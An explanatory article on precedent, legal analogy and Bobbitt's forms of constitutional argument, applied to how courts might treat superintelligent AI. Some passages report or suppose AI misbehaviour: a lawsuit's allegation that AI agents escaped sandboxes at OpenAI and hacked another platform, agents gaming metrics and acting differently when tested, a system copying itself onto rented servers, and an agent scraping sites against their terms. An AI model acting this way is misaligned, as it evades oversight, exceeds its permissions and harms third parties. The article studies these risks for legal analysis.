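# Precedent, analogy and superintelligent AI: how courts reason when no earlier case fits

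## Precedent, constitutional argument and superintelligence: the background

A precedent is an earlier court decision that later courts must or may rely on. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, lawyers argue from precedent in much of the law, and whole fields, including contract and trusts, grew out of court decisions rather than statutes. American constitutional law starts from a written text, but the text is short and the Supreme Court has spent more than two centuries interpreting it. The Congressional Research Service describes the Court's earlier decisions as the most commonly cited source of constitutional meaning.

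No court has decided a case about a superintelligent system, meaning an AI system that outperforms humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. When a case raises a question that no binding decision has answered, lawyers call it a case of first impression. A court with jurisdiction over such a case must still rule on it. Judges then often reason by analogy, treating the new case like an earlier one that is similar in a legally relevant way, or they use arguments that do not depend on precedent.

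### How a decision becomes a precedent

Precedents come from cases in which the parties dispute the law. In most lawsuits the parties agree on the law and dispute only what happened, so the court decides whose account to believe and sets no precedent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* divides the judgment in a case about a disputed point of law into five parts: the facts, the legal question, the court's reasoning, its ruling on the question, and the outcome (who wins).

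The encyclopedia's main example concerns a trustee, a person who manages property for someone else's benefit. The trustee wrongly gives some of the property to a recipient who acts in good faith, and the beneficiary sues to get it back. Suppose the court rules that anyone who receives trust property in breach of trust, without paying for it, must return it. That ruling is the holding (English lawyers say *ratio decidendi*), the part of the decision that settles the case and binds later courts. The judge may also remark on what would have happened had the recipient paid half the price. Such a remark is called *obiter dictum*, and it may persuade later judges but does not bind them.

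Judges seldom label their holdings, and even when they do, the exact wording is not binding, so later lawyers have to work out how broad the holding is. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and Britain's highest court held that the manufacturer could be liable to her although she had no contract with it. The facts fit a rule about drinks, anything people consume, articles for human use, or any object that can injure if made carelessly. The court's reasoning usually favors one level of generality, but sometimes it leaves the matter open. The choice matters a great deal for a new technology, because only a broad description of the holding would cover it.

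A later court can also distinguish a precedent, which means declining to follow it even though its holding seems to cover the case. Suppose another recipient of trust property also paid nothing for it, but has already pledged it as security for a loan. The court may let her keep it because she relied on the gift to her detriment, provided that the new, narrower rule would still give the same result in the earlier case. Even a trial court may distinguish a decision of the highest court in the country, but it may not draw a distinction which implies that the earlier court decided its case wrongly.

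### Which courts a precedent binds

Amar (2012), in *Putting Precedent in Its Place*, uses a land sale to distinguish two effects of a judgment. Jones agrees to sell land to Smith, who has recently arrived from England. Jones then gets a better offer and tries to escape the deal by citing a state law that bars foreigners from owning land. Smith responds with a federal statute that lets lawful immigrants own it, so the court must decide whether Congress had the power to pass that statute. The judgment settles who gets the land, and it binds Smith and Jones even if the court is mistaken. In later cases between other people, courts also give weight to the first court's answer about Congress's power, a practice called stare decisis, Latin for "to stand by things decided".

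Stare decisis is strict for lower courts. A federal trial judge must follow the court of appeals for that part of the country, and all American courts must follow the Supreme Court on the meaning of the federal Constitution. A judge who thinks the higher court was wrong still cannot overrule it. Appeal courts normally follow their own past decisions but can overrule them, under tests that vary from court to court and usually require more than a belief that the earlier decision was wrong. Critics of strict precedent in the Congressional Research Service survey argue that the Supreme Court should keep this power in constitutional cases because otherwise only an amendment could correct its mistakes, and an amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

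Predictability is a better reason for a court to follow a decision it believes to be wrong than equal treatment or people's expectations. Judges err and disagree with each other, and if each of them started afresh, nobody could plan around the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the equal treatment argument weak, though it is the obvious one, because the first litigant's mistaken win is no reason to repeat the mistake for the second. The argument from expectations is partly circular, because people expect courts to follow precedent only where courts already do so.

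Equality does have force where the law left a question open and the first court could properly have decided it either way. The encyclopedia gives the example of a person who innocently buys stolen goods. Some legal systems let the buyer keep the goods and others return them to the owner, and the two innocent parties may well have equally strong cases. Once a court has chosen, the next buyer has a fair claim to the same treatment. Courts ruling on new questions will sometimes face this kind of open choice.

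Civil-law countries, whose law rests on legislative codes, give precedent less formal weight than common-law countries do, but the difference is smaller in practice. Officially, French courts apply law and do not make it. The French law of civil wrongs rests on five short articles of the Civil Code, and a decision that cites none of them is legally flawed. Yet lawyers arguing over those articles in court cite a vast body of earlier cases, although French judgments have traditionally not mentioned these cases.

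### Six forms of constitutional argument

The legal scholar Philip Bobbitt sorted constitutional arguments by their form in a series of lectures at the University of Texas. In *Constitutional Fate*, Bobbitt (1980) identified six kinds of argument that American lawyers accept as legal argument. He pointed out that nobody argues a constitutional case from religious texts or sheer power. The Congressional Research Service uses the Supreme Court cases shown here beside the six kinds to illustrate similar arguments.

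- Textual argument takes the words of the Constitution as an ordinary reader would understand them today. Justice Hugo Black read the First Amendment's "Congress shall make no law" as a ban without exceptions, and he dissented in *Dennis v. United States* (1951) when the Court let Congress punish conspiracies to advocate the violent overthrow of the government.
- Historical argument asks what the people who framed and ratified a provision understood by it. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008) the Court relied on founding-era dictionaries and state constitutions to conclude that the Second Amendment protects an individual right to own guns.
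- Structural argument infers rules from the relationships that the Constitution sets up between branches of government, between the nation and the states, or between government and citizens. No clause mentions a right to travel between states. In *Crandall v. Nevada* (1868) the Court inferred one anyway and struck down a tax on people leaving Nevada.
- Doctrinal argument applies rules that come from precedent. *Dickerson v. United States* (2000) struck down a federal law that would in effect have overruled *Miranda v. Arizona*, the 1966 decision behind the warnings that American police give to suspects.
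- Prudential argument weighs the costs and benefits of a rule. In *United States v. Leon* (1984) the Court allowed evidence that police had gathered in good faith under a defective warrant, reasoning that excluding it would free guilty defendants and do little good in return.
- Ethical argument, in Bobbitt's special sense, appeals to the national ethos: the character of American institutions and of the people within them. In *Moore v. City of East Cleveland* (1977) a city had convicted a grandmother for sharing her home with a grandson whom its zoning rules did not count as family. The Court struck the rules down, and the leading opinion invoked the American tradition of the extended family.

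Other scholars count the forms of constitutional argument differently. Krishnamurthi (2026), in *The Many Ways of Constitutional Discourse*, notes one list of eleven and another of five, but prefers Bobbitt's because it is more restrictive. Lawyers and judges mix the forms freely. Bobbitt suggested marking up a Supreme Court opinion with a different colored pencil for each form, and expected most opinions to be multicolored.

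Doctrinal argument is the only one of the six kinds of argument that needs earlier cases. It relies on the rules and tests that judges have built to apply the Constitution in court. According to Amar, judges need these rules because the text had to be short enough for people to read and vote on. A rule may go well beyond the Constitution's words. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Court declared separate schools inherently unequal rather than requiring black families to prove inequality school by school. This gave lower courts a rule they could apply.

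A doctrinal argument needs earlier decisions to apply, but the other forms of constitutional argument can proceed without them. A textualist needs only the Constitution. Justice Black told a television interviewer "I don't care what anybody else has decided" and took a copy out of his coat pocket. A historical argument needs records from the founding, and a prudential one needs an estimate of consequences. People who argue in these ways do cite cases, but they can use them for other purposes. The leading opinion in *Moore*, for example, treated earlier family cases as evidence of what Americans value, which Bobbitt counts as an ethical use of precedent.

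A recent court order shows how a judge can decide a case without relying on doctrine. In January 2026 a federal judge in Texas freed a five-year-old boy and his father from immigration detention in a three-page order. Krishnamurthi identifies a textual argument in the order (the Fourth Amendment), a historical one (the Declaration of Independence), a structural one (the duty of courts to check the executive) and arguably an ethical one (two Bible verses about children and compassion), but lists no doctrinal argument. Critics, including law professors, called the order lawless. Krishnamurthi concludes that it was constitutional argument, but takes no position on whether it was correct.

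Doctrinal argument has another limit that matters for new technology even where precedents exist. According to Bobbitt, its force comes from reasoning about what a rule is for, and it fails when the old purpose has lost its hold and lawyers cannot agree on a new one. His example is Henry Hart, the leading theorist of doctrinal argument, who gave a series of lectures at Harvard in 1963 meant to show how judges could reason from the basic purposes of the law. Halfway through the last lecture, Hart told the audience that he had no principle for choosing those purposes, and sat down.

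The remaining forms of argument can support different outcomes, and Bobbitt does not rank them. He leaves the choice in hard cases to the judge's conscience. Bartrum (2013), in *Constitutional Value Judgments and Interpretive Theory Choice*, accepts that no objective rule compels the choice but finds Bobbitt's reliance on conscience inadequate, and asks judges to state openly which constitutional values led them to prefer one form over another. A judge with no precedent to follow therefore has many arguments available but no agreed way to settle conflicts among them.

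### The steps of an analogy

Lawyers use analogy when the facts of a case fall outside the holding of every precedent. Suppose, for example, that courts have so far read the holding of the ginger beer case to cover only food and drink, and a woman now sues over a tube of face cream.

1. Source case: a manufacturer was liable to a person who fell ill from contaminated ginger beer in an opaque bottle, although the two had no contract.
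2. New case: a sealed tube of face cream contains a cleaning chemical and burns the woman's skin. The cream was a gift, so she has no contract with anyone.
3. Shared feature: both products reached the user sealed, just as they left the factory.
4. Reason the feature matters: only the manufacturer had a real chance to catch the defect, and the user could not protect herself by looking.
5. Result: the maker of the cream is liable too, unless some difference between the cases defeats the reason. If a shopkeeper had opened the tube and refilled it, the analogy would fail.

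The argument depends most on the fourth step. Any two cases share some features, but most of these are irrelevant, such as the fact that both products were for sale in shops. Relevance also depends on the legal question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that knives resemble guns if the issue is weapons, but teaspoons if the issue is cutlery.

Analogies vary in strength, and courts are not bound to follow them. If the law allows people to consent to a tattoo, it can easily be extended to let them consent to a decorative brand. The analogy between boxing and sadomasochism is much weaker, though both involve deliberate harm. A court may also refuse to extend a decision because it finds the reason behind it unpersuasive. English law long held that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife, but by the twentieth century lawyers increasingly saw that rule as archaic, and nobody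 proposed extending it to unmarried couples who lived together. Courts use analogy constantly, though legal theorists disagree over whether it is a distinct kind of reasoning.

### Superintelligent systems and current AI

Definitions of superintelligence differ in detail. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) uses the term for AI agents that can generally outperform humans in cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities. AI agents are programs that pursue goals with little or no supervision. A program that beats every human at chess or at proving theorems is not superintelligent in this sense if it falls short elsewhere. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a related but somewhat less demanding term. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work".

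Public AI systems do not yet meet the definition of superintelligence, but they are quickly getting closer. Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, can independently carry out software engineering tasks that skilled engineers typically do, and other agents conduct market research, build product prototypes and make travel arrangements. Kolt acknowledges that some researchers dispute whether superintelligence is feasible, but thinks that agents are arguably beginning to show the speed, scale and intelligence it would require, and that it is prudent to consider the legal consequences now.

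Kolt expects advanced AI agents to act in ways that would break the law if a person did the same, to use contracts and perhaps lawsuits to get what they need, and to help write, interpret and enforce legal rules. Kolt gives the example of a start-up founder who gives market research to an AI agent, which then copies material from websites, disregarding their terms of service. A court would have to decide who, if anyone, is responsible for an act that no human chose.

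## What is missing when no court has ruled on superintelligent systems

The statement that superintelligence has no precedent can mean three different things:

- No case has these facts. Courts have not yet decided a dispute in which the acts of a superintelligent system mattered.
- No rule covers these facts. A judge would find nothing in the Constitution, statutes or earlier holdings that applies to them.
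- The existing rules rest on premises that would no longer hold. A rule applies by its words, but it works only if certain things are true of those it governs, and they are not true of the system.

Courts routinely deal with new facts, and a legislature can supply a missing rule. When an assumption behind a rule stops being true, the problem is harder to notice, because a judge can apply the rule correctly and still defeat its purpose.

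### Why no case has these facts

No court has yet had the facts of a superintelligence case before it, because no public system meets the definition of superintelligence and American federal courts cannot rule on hypothetical ones. Article III of the Constitution gives these courts power over "cases" and "controversies", which they interpret as live disputes between parties with something at stake. In 1793 George Washington's government sent the Supreme Court 29 questions about the country's duties toward France and Britain, which were at war. The justices declined to answer, and federal courts have refused to give advisory opinions ever since.

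Some courts give advisory opinions. The governor or legislature of Massachusetts can ask the state's highest court for its opinion on an important question of law. Canada's government can refer questions to the Supreme Court of Canada, which in 1998 answered one about whether Quebec could secede on its own. A Canadian government could in principle ask about superintelligent systems before anyone builds one. Even in American federal courts, which don't give advisory opinions, a company that faces a credible threat of prosecution can often challenge a new law without breaking it first. A court could therefore rule on a law about superintelligence well before any court rules on what a superintelligent system did.

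On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in a California state court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a general state law against unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, including the development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and no judge had ruled by the following day. Any ruling would concern companies trying to build such a system, and a California trial court's decision would not bind other courts.

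### Rules that would already apply

Many existing rules would cover the acts of a superintelligent system, either because their wording is general or because legislatures have already dealt with software. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, gives the example of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted. It makes contracts valid even when programs make them, without recognizing the programs as persons. The program's mistakes count as the user's, much as a slip of the pen binds the writer.

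Newer statutes mention AI directly. Kolt points out that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act both refer to the risk that a model will do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. In the case of the start-up founder whose AI agent ignored websites' terms of service, a judge could turn to contract and copyright law. The judge would have no earlier decision on how those rules apply when the founder neither ordered the copying nor knew about it, but judges routinely fill gaps of this kind.

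Existing law even covers the legal status of AI agents. They are not legal persons, so they cannot sue in their own name. Kolt notes that they might get around this by hiring people, and that several websites already offer humans for hire to AI agents. Chesterman thinks most legal systems could make an AI system a legal person, but that none has to and all should currently refrain. The claim that no rule covers superintelligent systems is therefore mostly false. Whether the rules would still work depends on whether their premises hold for such systems.

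### A human behind each act

Lawyers long treated computers as tools and attributed anything a computer did to a person. Chesterman argues that this assumption is hard to sustain now that trading algorithms can wipe a trillion dollars from markets in minutes. Negligence law assumes a chain of human causes, as does vicarious liability, which makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work.

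The plaintiffs in the California case allege that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped from protected environments inside OpenAI and hacked another company's online platform, and that OpenAI did not notice for days. On this account, no human chose to attack the platform, but its owner would still know which company to sue. Courts can impose liability for harm that no human chose to cause. For example, the keeper of a tiger has to pay for the injuries it causes, however careful the keeper was. For the near term, Chesterman recommends traceable code, strict duties of oversight and requiring those responsible for AI systems to set money aside for possible harm.

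The premise would fail completely if a system had no identifiable owner or developer, for example because it had copied itself onto rented servers and was paying its own bills. A legislature could respond by making the system itself liable. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Chesterman objects that the manufacturer of a self-driving car could then tell accident victims to seek compensation from the car, which has no assets.

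### Sanctions that deter

Under one old theory, which Kolt traces to the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, a law is a command backed by the threat of punishment. Courts or regulators could punish an AI agent by confiscating its assets, barring it from certain activities, altering it or destroying it. Kolt sees three difficulties. Developers may not want to build in penalties that cost them business, humans may be unable to disable a system more capable than they are, and the system's motives may differ so much from ours that threats have no effect on it.

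Fines and damages can still deter the companies that build AI, but only up to what those companies own. The California plaintiffs cite a stock market filing in which Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the insurance industry can cover. If that is right, Chesterman's proposal for advance funding would work for ordinary accidents but not for the worst ones. The same problem can arise with systems much less capable than a superintelligence, because they too can cause more damage than a company can pay for.

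Kolt considers an alternative from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who observed that many people follow the law because they accept it as a standard for their own conduct, whether or not anyone would punish them. An AI agent with this attitude might also respect a law's purpose and not just its wording. Kolt doubts that developers can reliably produce this attitude, because agents tend to find shortcuts that score well on a measure without achieving its goal, and because they often recognize when they are being tested and behave differently.

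### Intent and reasonable care

Most serious crimes require a guilty mind, or *mens rea*, and negligence law compares a defendant with a reasonable person. Kolt describes two ways of extending such rules to AI agents. Lawmakers could write new definitions, such as a standard for a "reasonable robot" or a test for when an algorithm intends something. Developers could instead design agents to avoid doing anything that would be unlawful if a human did it, a rule similar to the wording of the California and New York statutes.

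Comparing an AI agent's act with a human's avoids any claim about what goes on inside the machine, but the court must still consider intent. Murder, manslaughter and a blameless accident can look the same from outside and differ only in the person's state of mind. A judge who asks whether the agent's act would have been murder if a human had done it must first decide what that imaginary human was thinking.

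Negligence is easier for courts to apply, because they can compare what an AI agent did with what other agents or careful people would have done. They would still have to decide how high to set the standard. Kolt warns that laws written by AI systems might require precautions that no human could take.

### Overseers who can understand

Courts and regulators expect to be able to follow the reasons of those they supervise, at least with expert help. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) calls the underlying assumption cognitive comparability, meaning a rough parity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. Rost distinguishes opaque reasoning, which we lack the tools or permission to inspect, from incomprehensible reasoning, which no human could follow even with full access.

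Courts have already dealt with software whose workings they could not inspect. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes, although its developer kept the method secret. The court required written warnings about the program's limitations and did not let it determine sentences. COMPAS is a fairly simple statistical model, so a human could have understood it if the company had disclosed how it worked.

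Central banks show how oversight works when experts know more than their overseers. They publish minutes, their leaders testify before legislatures, and politicians can replace those leaders. If the minutes are vague, testimony and appointments still provide a check, because legislators and their economists can judge for themselves whether inflation is on target. Rost argues that these checks would all fail together for a superintelligent system, since each depends on overseers who can evaluate the system's performance.

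Rost tests this on an imagined system with a limited role in government, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Humans can override it and must regularly renew its mandate, and it tries to do its job. Rost applies six conditions from political theory and AI safety research, and finds that the arrangement fails four of them whatever the details of its design. Better institutions might solve two of these failures: the steady pressure to expand the system's powers and the danger of relying on a single system. Rost thinks the other two need new theory, because nobody has worked out how citizens could accept reasons they cannot understand or contest the decisions of something far more capable than they are.

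One could object that Rost's conditions come from democratic theory, so a system that humans cannot understand was bound to fail them. Rost replies that the same conditions give mixed results for existing institutions, with central banks doing well on accountability and sentencing software doing worse on legitimacy. This answers the objection only in part, because it shows that the conditions can tell ordinary institutions apart but does not show that any superintelligent system could meet them.

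The argument also applies less widely in court than in government. A judge can find that a system emptied a bank account, and order the system's owner to repay the money, without understanding why the system did it. Understanding matters when the legal question is whether a decision was justified, as when a court reviews the reasons a government agency gives for a rule.

### How far the corporation is a fair comparison

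Corporations are the obvious comparison for a powerful nonhuman actor. Kolt points out that law has dealt for centuries with corporations and governments whose abilities exceed any individual's, and calls its record mixed. Lawyers have had to ask what a "reasonable corporation" would do and whether a government can have a guilty mind.

The comparison with corporations shows that a legal system can give rights and duties to something other than a human. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the Supreme Court described a corporation as an artificial being that exists "only in contemplation of law". Since legislatures can create corporations, they can also create other kinds of artificial person.

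Corporate personhood is much weaker as evidence that existing rules would control a superintelligent system recognized as a legal person. A corporation is a group of people, as Chesterman stresses, and its decisions ultimately trace back to human beings. This is why the rules on intent and punishment work reasonably well for companies. American federal courts find a company's intent in the minds of its employees, and a fine worries managers and shareholders. A superintelligent system might have no such people inside it. Kolt adds that corporations have used their legal rights to shape the law in their favor, which is a reason for caution about giving AI agents the same rights.

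Animals are the other common comparison, and courts have resisted treating them as legal persons. In 2014 a New York appeals court refused to recognize a chimpanzee named Tommy as a legal person, reasoning that rights come with duties that a chimpanzee cannot bear. Critics replied that infants are legal persons even though they have no duties either. A superintelligent system could probably carry out duties better than a chimpanzee or an infant, so the court's reasoning would not exclude it from personhood, although the judges were clearly not considering machines.

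### The case that general rules are enough

In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, told a conference on internet law that the subject made no more sense than "the law of the horse". Courts have decided many cases about horse sales, kicks, races and veterinary care. Easterbrook thought a course on them would be shallow, because the sales belong to contract law and the kicks to the law of injuries. He argued that lawyers should learn the general rules and apply them to computers as they do to horses. He also warned that lawmakers are likely to make mistakes when they write special rules for a fast-changing technology they poorly understand.

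The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig answered in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) with the example of laws against selling pornography to children. These laws worked in shops because a shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child. Website operators in the 1990s had no way to tell. The same rule could apply to both sellers, but it depended on their being able to see a customer's age, an assumption nobody had needed to write down. Lessig concluded that the design of the physical world or of software regulates behavior alongside law, social norms and markets, and that lawyers can learn from cyberspace how these work together.

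Lessig's reply supports the claim about failed premises, but it does not refute Easterbrook on whether general rules apply. The ban on selling to children made as much sense online as in a shop, but online sellers had no way to check ages. Lessig proposed using law to change the software. Kolt observes that this remedy becomes circular if AI agents write both the software and the law.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for continuity in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to spread over decades as organizations adapt. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. Audits, monitoring and restricted permissions can limit a system even when its supervisors are less intelligent. If they are right, Rost's premise matters less than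 it seems, and courts will decide many ordinary AI disputes before they face a superintelligent system.

Courts will probably decide many such disputes first, and those decisions will give later judges something to reason from. Confidence that AI systems can be controlled is harder to share after the events of 2026. If the allegations in the California complaint are accurate, agents escaped restrictions at one of the companies best placed to enforce them. Courts applying general rules also tend to judge acts one at a time. Kolt imagines billions of agents making rapid decisions that are each harmless and lawful but destructive in combination.

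Every case is new in some respect. No two car crashes involve the same drivers, street and weather, yet courts apply the same law of negligence to all of them. If new facts alone freed judges from earlier decisions, no precedent would bind anyone. Anyone who argues that superintelligence makes an existing rule inapplicable therefore has to identify the premise behind that rule and show that it does not hold for the system. Greater intelligence alone is not enough to show this, since human fraudsters are subject to the same law however intelligent they are.

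### What judges use when precedent runs out

A judge without a precedent can still use the other forms of constitutional argument in Bobbitt's list. One is history, which can draw on old laws and records where no court decisions exist. The Supreme Court's gun cases show that arguing from history still involves analogy.

When the Court decided *Heller* in 2008, it had few earlier decisions to work with and called the case its first in-depth examination of the Second Amendment. It rejected the idea that the amendment protects only weapons that existed in the eighteenth century. The Court reasoned that the right to bear arms extends to modern guns, just as freedom of speech covers modern means of communication.

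In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court turned this use of history into a test. It struck down a New York law that required people to show a special need for self-protection to carry a concealed handgun in public. Michael Dorf, a constitutional scholar, writes on the blog Dorf on Law (2026) that a court first asks whether a law infringes the Second Amendment right and, if so, whether it fits well enough within the country's history and tradition of firearms regulation.

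To answer the second question, the government has to find a historical analogue, an older law similar enough to the modern one. If the problem already existed in the eighteenth century, the lack of a similar law from that time counts against the modern law. The Court added that "unprecedented societal concerns or dramatic technological changes may require a more nuanced approach". It said judges in such cases will often have to reason by analogy, and told them to compare how and why the old and new laws burden armed self-defense.

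This argument has the same form as the one from ginger beer to face cream. The older law is the source case, the burden on gun owners is the shared feature, and the purpose of the burden is why that feature matters. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bruen and CASA* (2025) calls the method "analogical originalism", after originalism, the view that the Constitution keeps the meaning it had when it was adopted. The historical version is harder because a court decision usually comes with reasons, but an eighteenth-century statute often does not, so the judge has to work out what it was for.

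The result depends heavily on how broadly the judge describes that purpose. *United States v. Rahimi* (2024) concerned a federal law that bars people under domestic violence restraining orders from having guns. An appeals court struck the law down because it found no close enough historical match. The Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one, relying on old laws that required people who threatened others to post a bond and on laws against carrying weapons to terrify the public. It said the modern law needed to match the principles behind those laws, not their details.

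Two years later the Court read the history more narrowly. In *United States v. Hemani* (2026), the government defended a ban on gun possession by drug users by comparing it to early laws against habitual drunkards. The Court held that the ban was unconstitutional as applied to a regular marijuana user. According to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Backs Right of Some Drug Users to Possess Guns* (2026), Justice Neil Gorsuch found that the old laws differed from the ban in whom they targeted, what they were for and how they worked. A week later, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court invalidates Hawaii gun possession law* (2026), the Court ruled 6–3 that a colonial ban on hunting on private land could not justify Hawaii's ban on carrying guns onto private property without the owner's consent.

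Lower courts have used the remark about technology. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Boston let Rhode Island keep its ban on high-capacity magazines, partly because early governments had limited how much gunpowder a person could store. The judges reasoned that both measures reduced the danger that one person could kill many others at once. They accepted a looser comparison because the technology was new, but they still needed an earlier law to compare with the ban.

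Some judges and scholars doubt that the method restrains anyone. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson called *Bruen* "unworkable" in *Hemani*, according to NTD's *Supreme Court Narrows Law That Bars Drug Users From Owning Guns*. Dorf argues in *What SCOTUS Could Learn From the New Constitution for Claude*, published on Dorf on Law, that history often leaves contested questions open and that justices use it to mask their own values. The *Bruen* test governs only gun laws, but a judge who looked for the historical counterpart of a rule about superintelligent systems would face the same problem to a greater degree. Early American legislatures never regulated a machine that could reason, so the outcome would depend on which old practice the judge chose and how broadly the judge described its purpose.

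### Reasoning about cases nobody has brought

Kolt, Chesterman and Rost all reason about disputes that have not happened. Such analysis can prove that a rule depends on a premise, because the evidence is the rule and the reasons courts have given for it. It can also show that a conclusion does not follow. For instance, companies are legal persons, but that does not prove that fines would deter a machine.

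Analysis alone cannot prove that the premise will fail in practice. Rost concedes that if the reasoning of superintelligent systems is merely opaque, better tools for inspecting it could solve a problem that now seems to need new theory. Only research on actual systems can determine whether opacity is the only obstacle.

It is also a poor guide to how judges will rule. The two courts in *Rahimi* applied the same test to the same law and reached opposite results. The first case may not raise the question scholars have prepared for, since the parties choose what to dispute and judges often decide on the narrowest ground available. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, private plaintiffs must show that they have lost money or property. If the four nonprofit groups cannot do so, the judge can dismiss their case without addressing superintelligence.

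## Theories of how legal analogy works

Judges routinely compare new cases with old ones, but legal theorists disagree about what makes one comparison better than another. Some think lawyers have a skill for seeing which similarities matter. Others think a judge who calls two cases similar has already applied a rule or made a policy choice. Many of them argue over the same case, which involved a theft on a Hudson River steamboat.

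### The steamboat case

On a June night in 1889, Harry Adams traveled from New York to Albany on the steamer *Drew*. He locked his stateroom door, fastened the windows and went to bed, leaving $160 in his clothes. A thief apparently reached in through a window and took it. The jury found that Adams had not been careless. The only question on appeal was whether the steamboat company had to repay him even without proof that it had been careless.

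Under earlier decisions, innkeepers had to make good their guests' losses without proof of negligence. But the New York Court of Appeals had held in *Carpenter* that railroads did not have to do so for passengers in sleeping cars. In *Adams v. New Jersey Steamboat Co* (1896), Judge O'Brien wrote for a unanimous court that the steamer was "for all practical purposes, a floating inn", so the company had to pay.

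O'Brien explained that the law was strict with innkeepers because guests have to trust them and innkeepers have every opportunity to steal. Steamboat passengers paid for a room for the same reasons as inn guests and ran the same risk. The company would already have been liable for money in a passenger's trunk, he said, and he saw no good reason to treat money in his clothes differently. He distinguished sleeping cars because the passenger's main contract was with the railroad, the berth was an optional comfort "of modern origin", and nobody in an open berth expects the security of a locked room.

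That last point could support the opposite result. A person in an open berth is easier to rob than one behind a locked door, so there is at least as much reason for a rule meant to protect trusting passengers while they sleep to cover trains. A theory of legal analogy should explain whether O'Brien was entitled to draw the line where he did, and why.

### Levi: categories that grow and break down

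In *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949), the law professor Edward Levi described legal rules as categories that change gradually as judges apply them. A judge sees a similarity between two cases, states the rule behind the first and applies it to the second. Each new case brings something into the category or keeps something out.

Levi's best-known example is the liability of manufacturers to people who had not bought from them. Courts generally refused to impose it but made an exception for dangerous products. By 1916 the exception covered mislabeled poison, a scaffold, a coffee urn and bottles of hair wash and soda, but not a carriage, a circular saw, an oil lamp or a steam boiler. Then the New York Court of Appeals heard *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.*, a case about a car with a defective wooden wheel. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held Buick liable, reasoning that a product counts as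 dangerous if careless manufacture is reasonably certain to put lives at risk. A badly made steam boiler would also meet that test, so the old list no longer made sense. Levi saw a cycle in which courts build up a concept, keep it fixed for a while and finally break it down.

*Adams* comes early in such a cycle, when judges were extending "inn" to cover a ship. Levi's account describes this well but gives judges little guidance, because he left each judge to choose which similarity matters and thought the range of choice was wide.

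Levi believed that judges have even more freedom in constitutional cases. Once a court had settled what a statute meant, he wanted later courts to keep to that meaning, so that legislators would take responsibility for any change. A constitution is different because its general words contain the community's conflicting ideals, and a court can always set aside its earlier opinions and return to the text. If Levi is right, an early ruling that fitted superintelligent systems into a constitutional category would be less secure than an early interpretation of a statute.

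### Sunstein: agreement without a full theory

Cass Sunstein's account starts from the political problem that courts must decide cases even though judges and citizens disagree about justice, property and free speech. In his Tanner Lectures, given in the 1990s, Sunstein argued that people who disagree about fundamental values can often agree on particular cases. He calls these "incompletely theorized agreements".

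Alexander, in *Bad Beginnings* (1996), rejects this account but illustrates it well with English cases on lost property. Courts had let a finder keep banknotes from a shop floor, but had given gold rings from the bottom of a pool to the landowner. A later court let the finder keep a brooch found on a window frame in a house whose owner had never lived there. People with opposed theories of property can agree that the brooch is more like the banknotes than the rings.

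In *Analogical Reasoning* (2021), Sunstein divides the process into five steps, much like those that led from ginger beer to face cream. He considers the fourth step, finding the principle behind the earlier result, the hardest. He thinks judges can manage it because a modest principle is often enough. In *Adams*, one judge might have worried about dishonest crews, another about helpless travelers and a third about consistency with the rule on trunks. They could all have joined the opinion without agreeing on which concern mattered most.

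Sunstein argues that courts should move in small steps. His account is most useful when judges already share an intuition about the case. Someone who thought that sleeping cars were obviously a kind of inn would learn little from it.

### Brewer: a rule inferred from examples

In *Exemplary Reasoning*, Brewer (1996) tries to show how the comparison and the rule work together. The judge starts in doubt because earlier cases support both outcomes, and guesses at a rule that would sort those cases correctly. Brewer calls this step abduction, the kind of inference a scientist uses to form a hypothesis that explains an observation. The judge then asks what could justify the rule, and adjusts the rule or the justification until they fit each other and the cases. Finally, the judge applies the rule to the new case by deduction.

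A judge in *Adams* could have considered at least three rules:

- Anyone who rents travelers a place to sleep is liable without proof of negligence. This explains the inn cases but contradicts *Carpenter*.
- Anyone who rents travelers a private room is liable. This fits both the inns and the sleeping cars, and Adams wins.
- Anyone who takes entire charge of a traveler, providing both the room and everything else, is liable. This also fits the earlier cases, and Adams wins again.

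If a train had private rooms, a court would have to choose between the last two rules. In *Arthur v. Pullman Co*, a passenger sued over baggage left in a stateroom on a train. The room was private, but the sleeping-car company did not have entire charge of the journey. The judge said there was no need to consider either *Adams* or *Carpenter*, because there was enough evidence of negligence for a trial. The porter had said the baggage would be safe and had a key to the room, but the passenger had no key.

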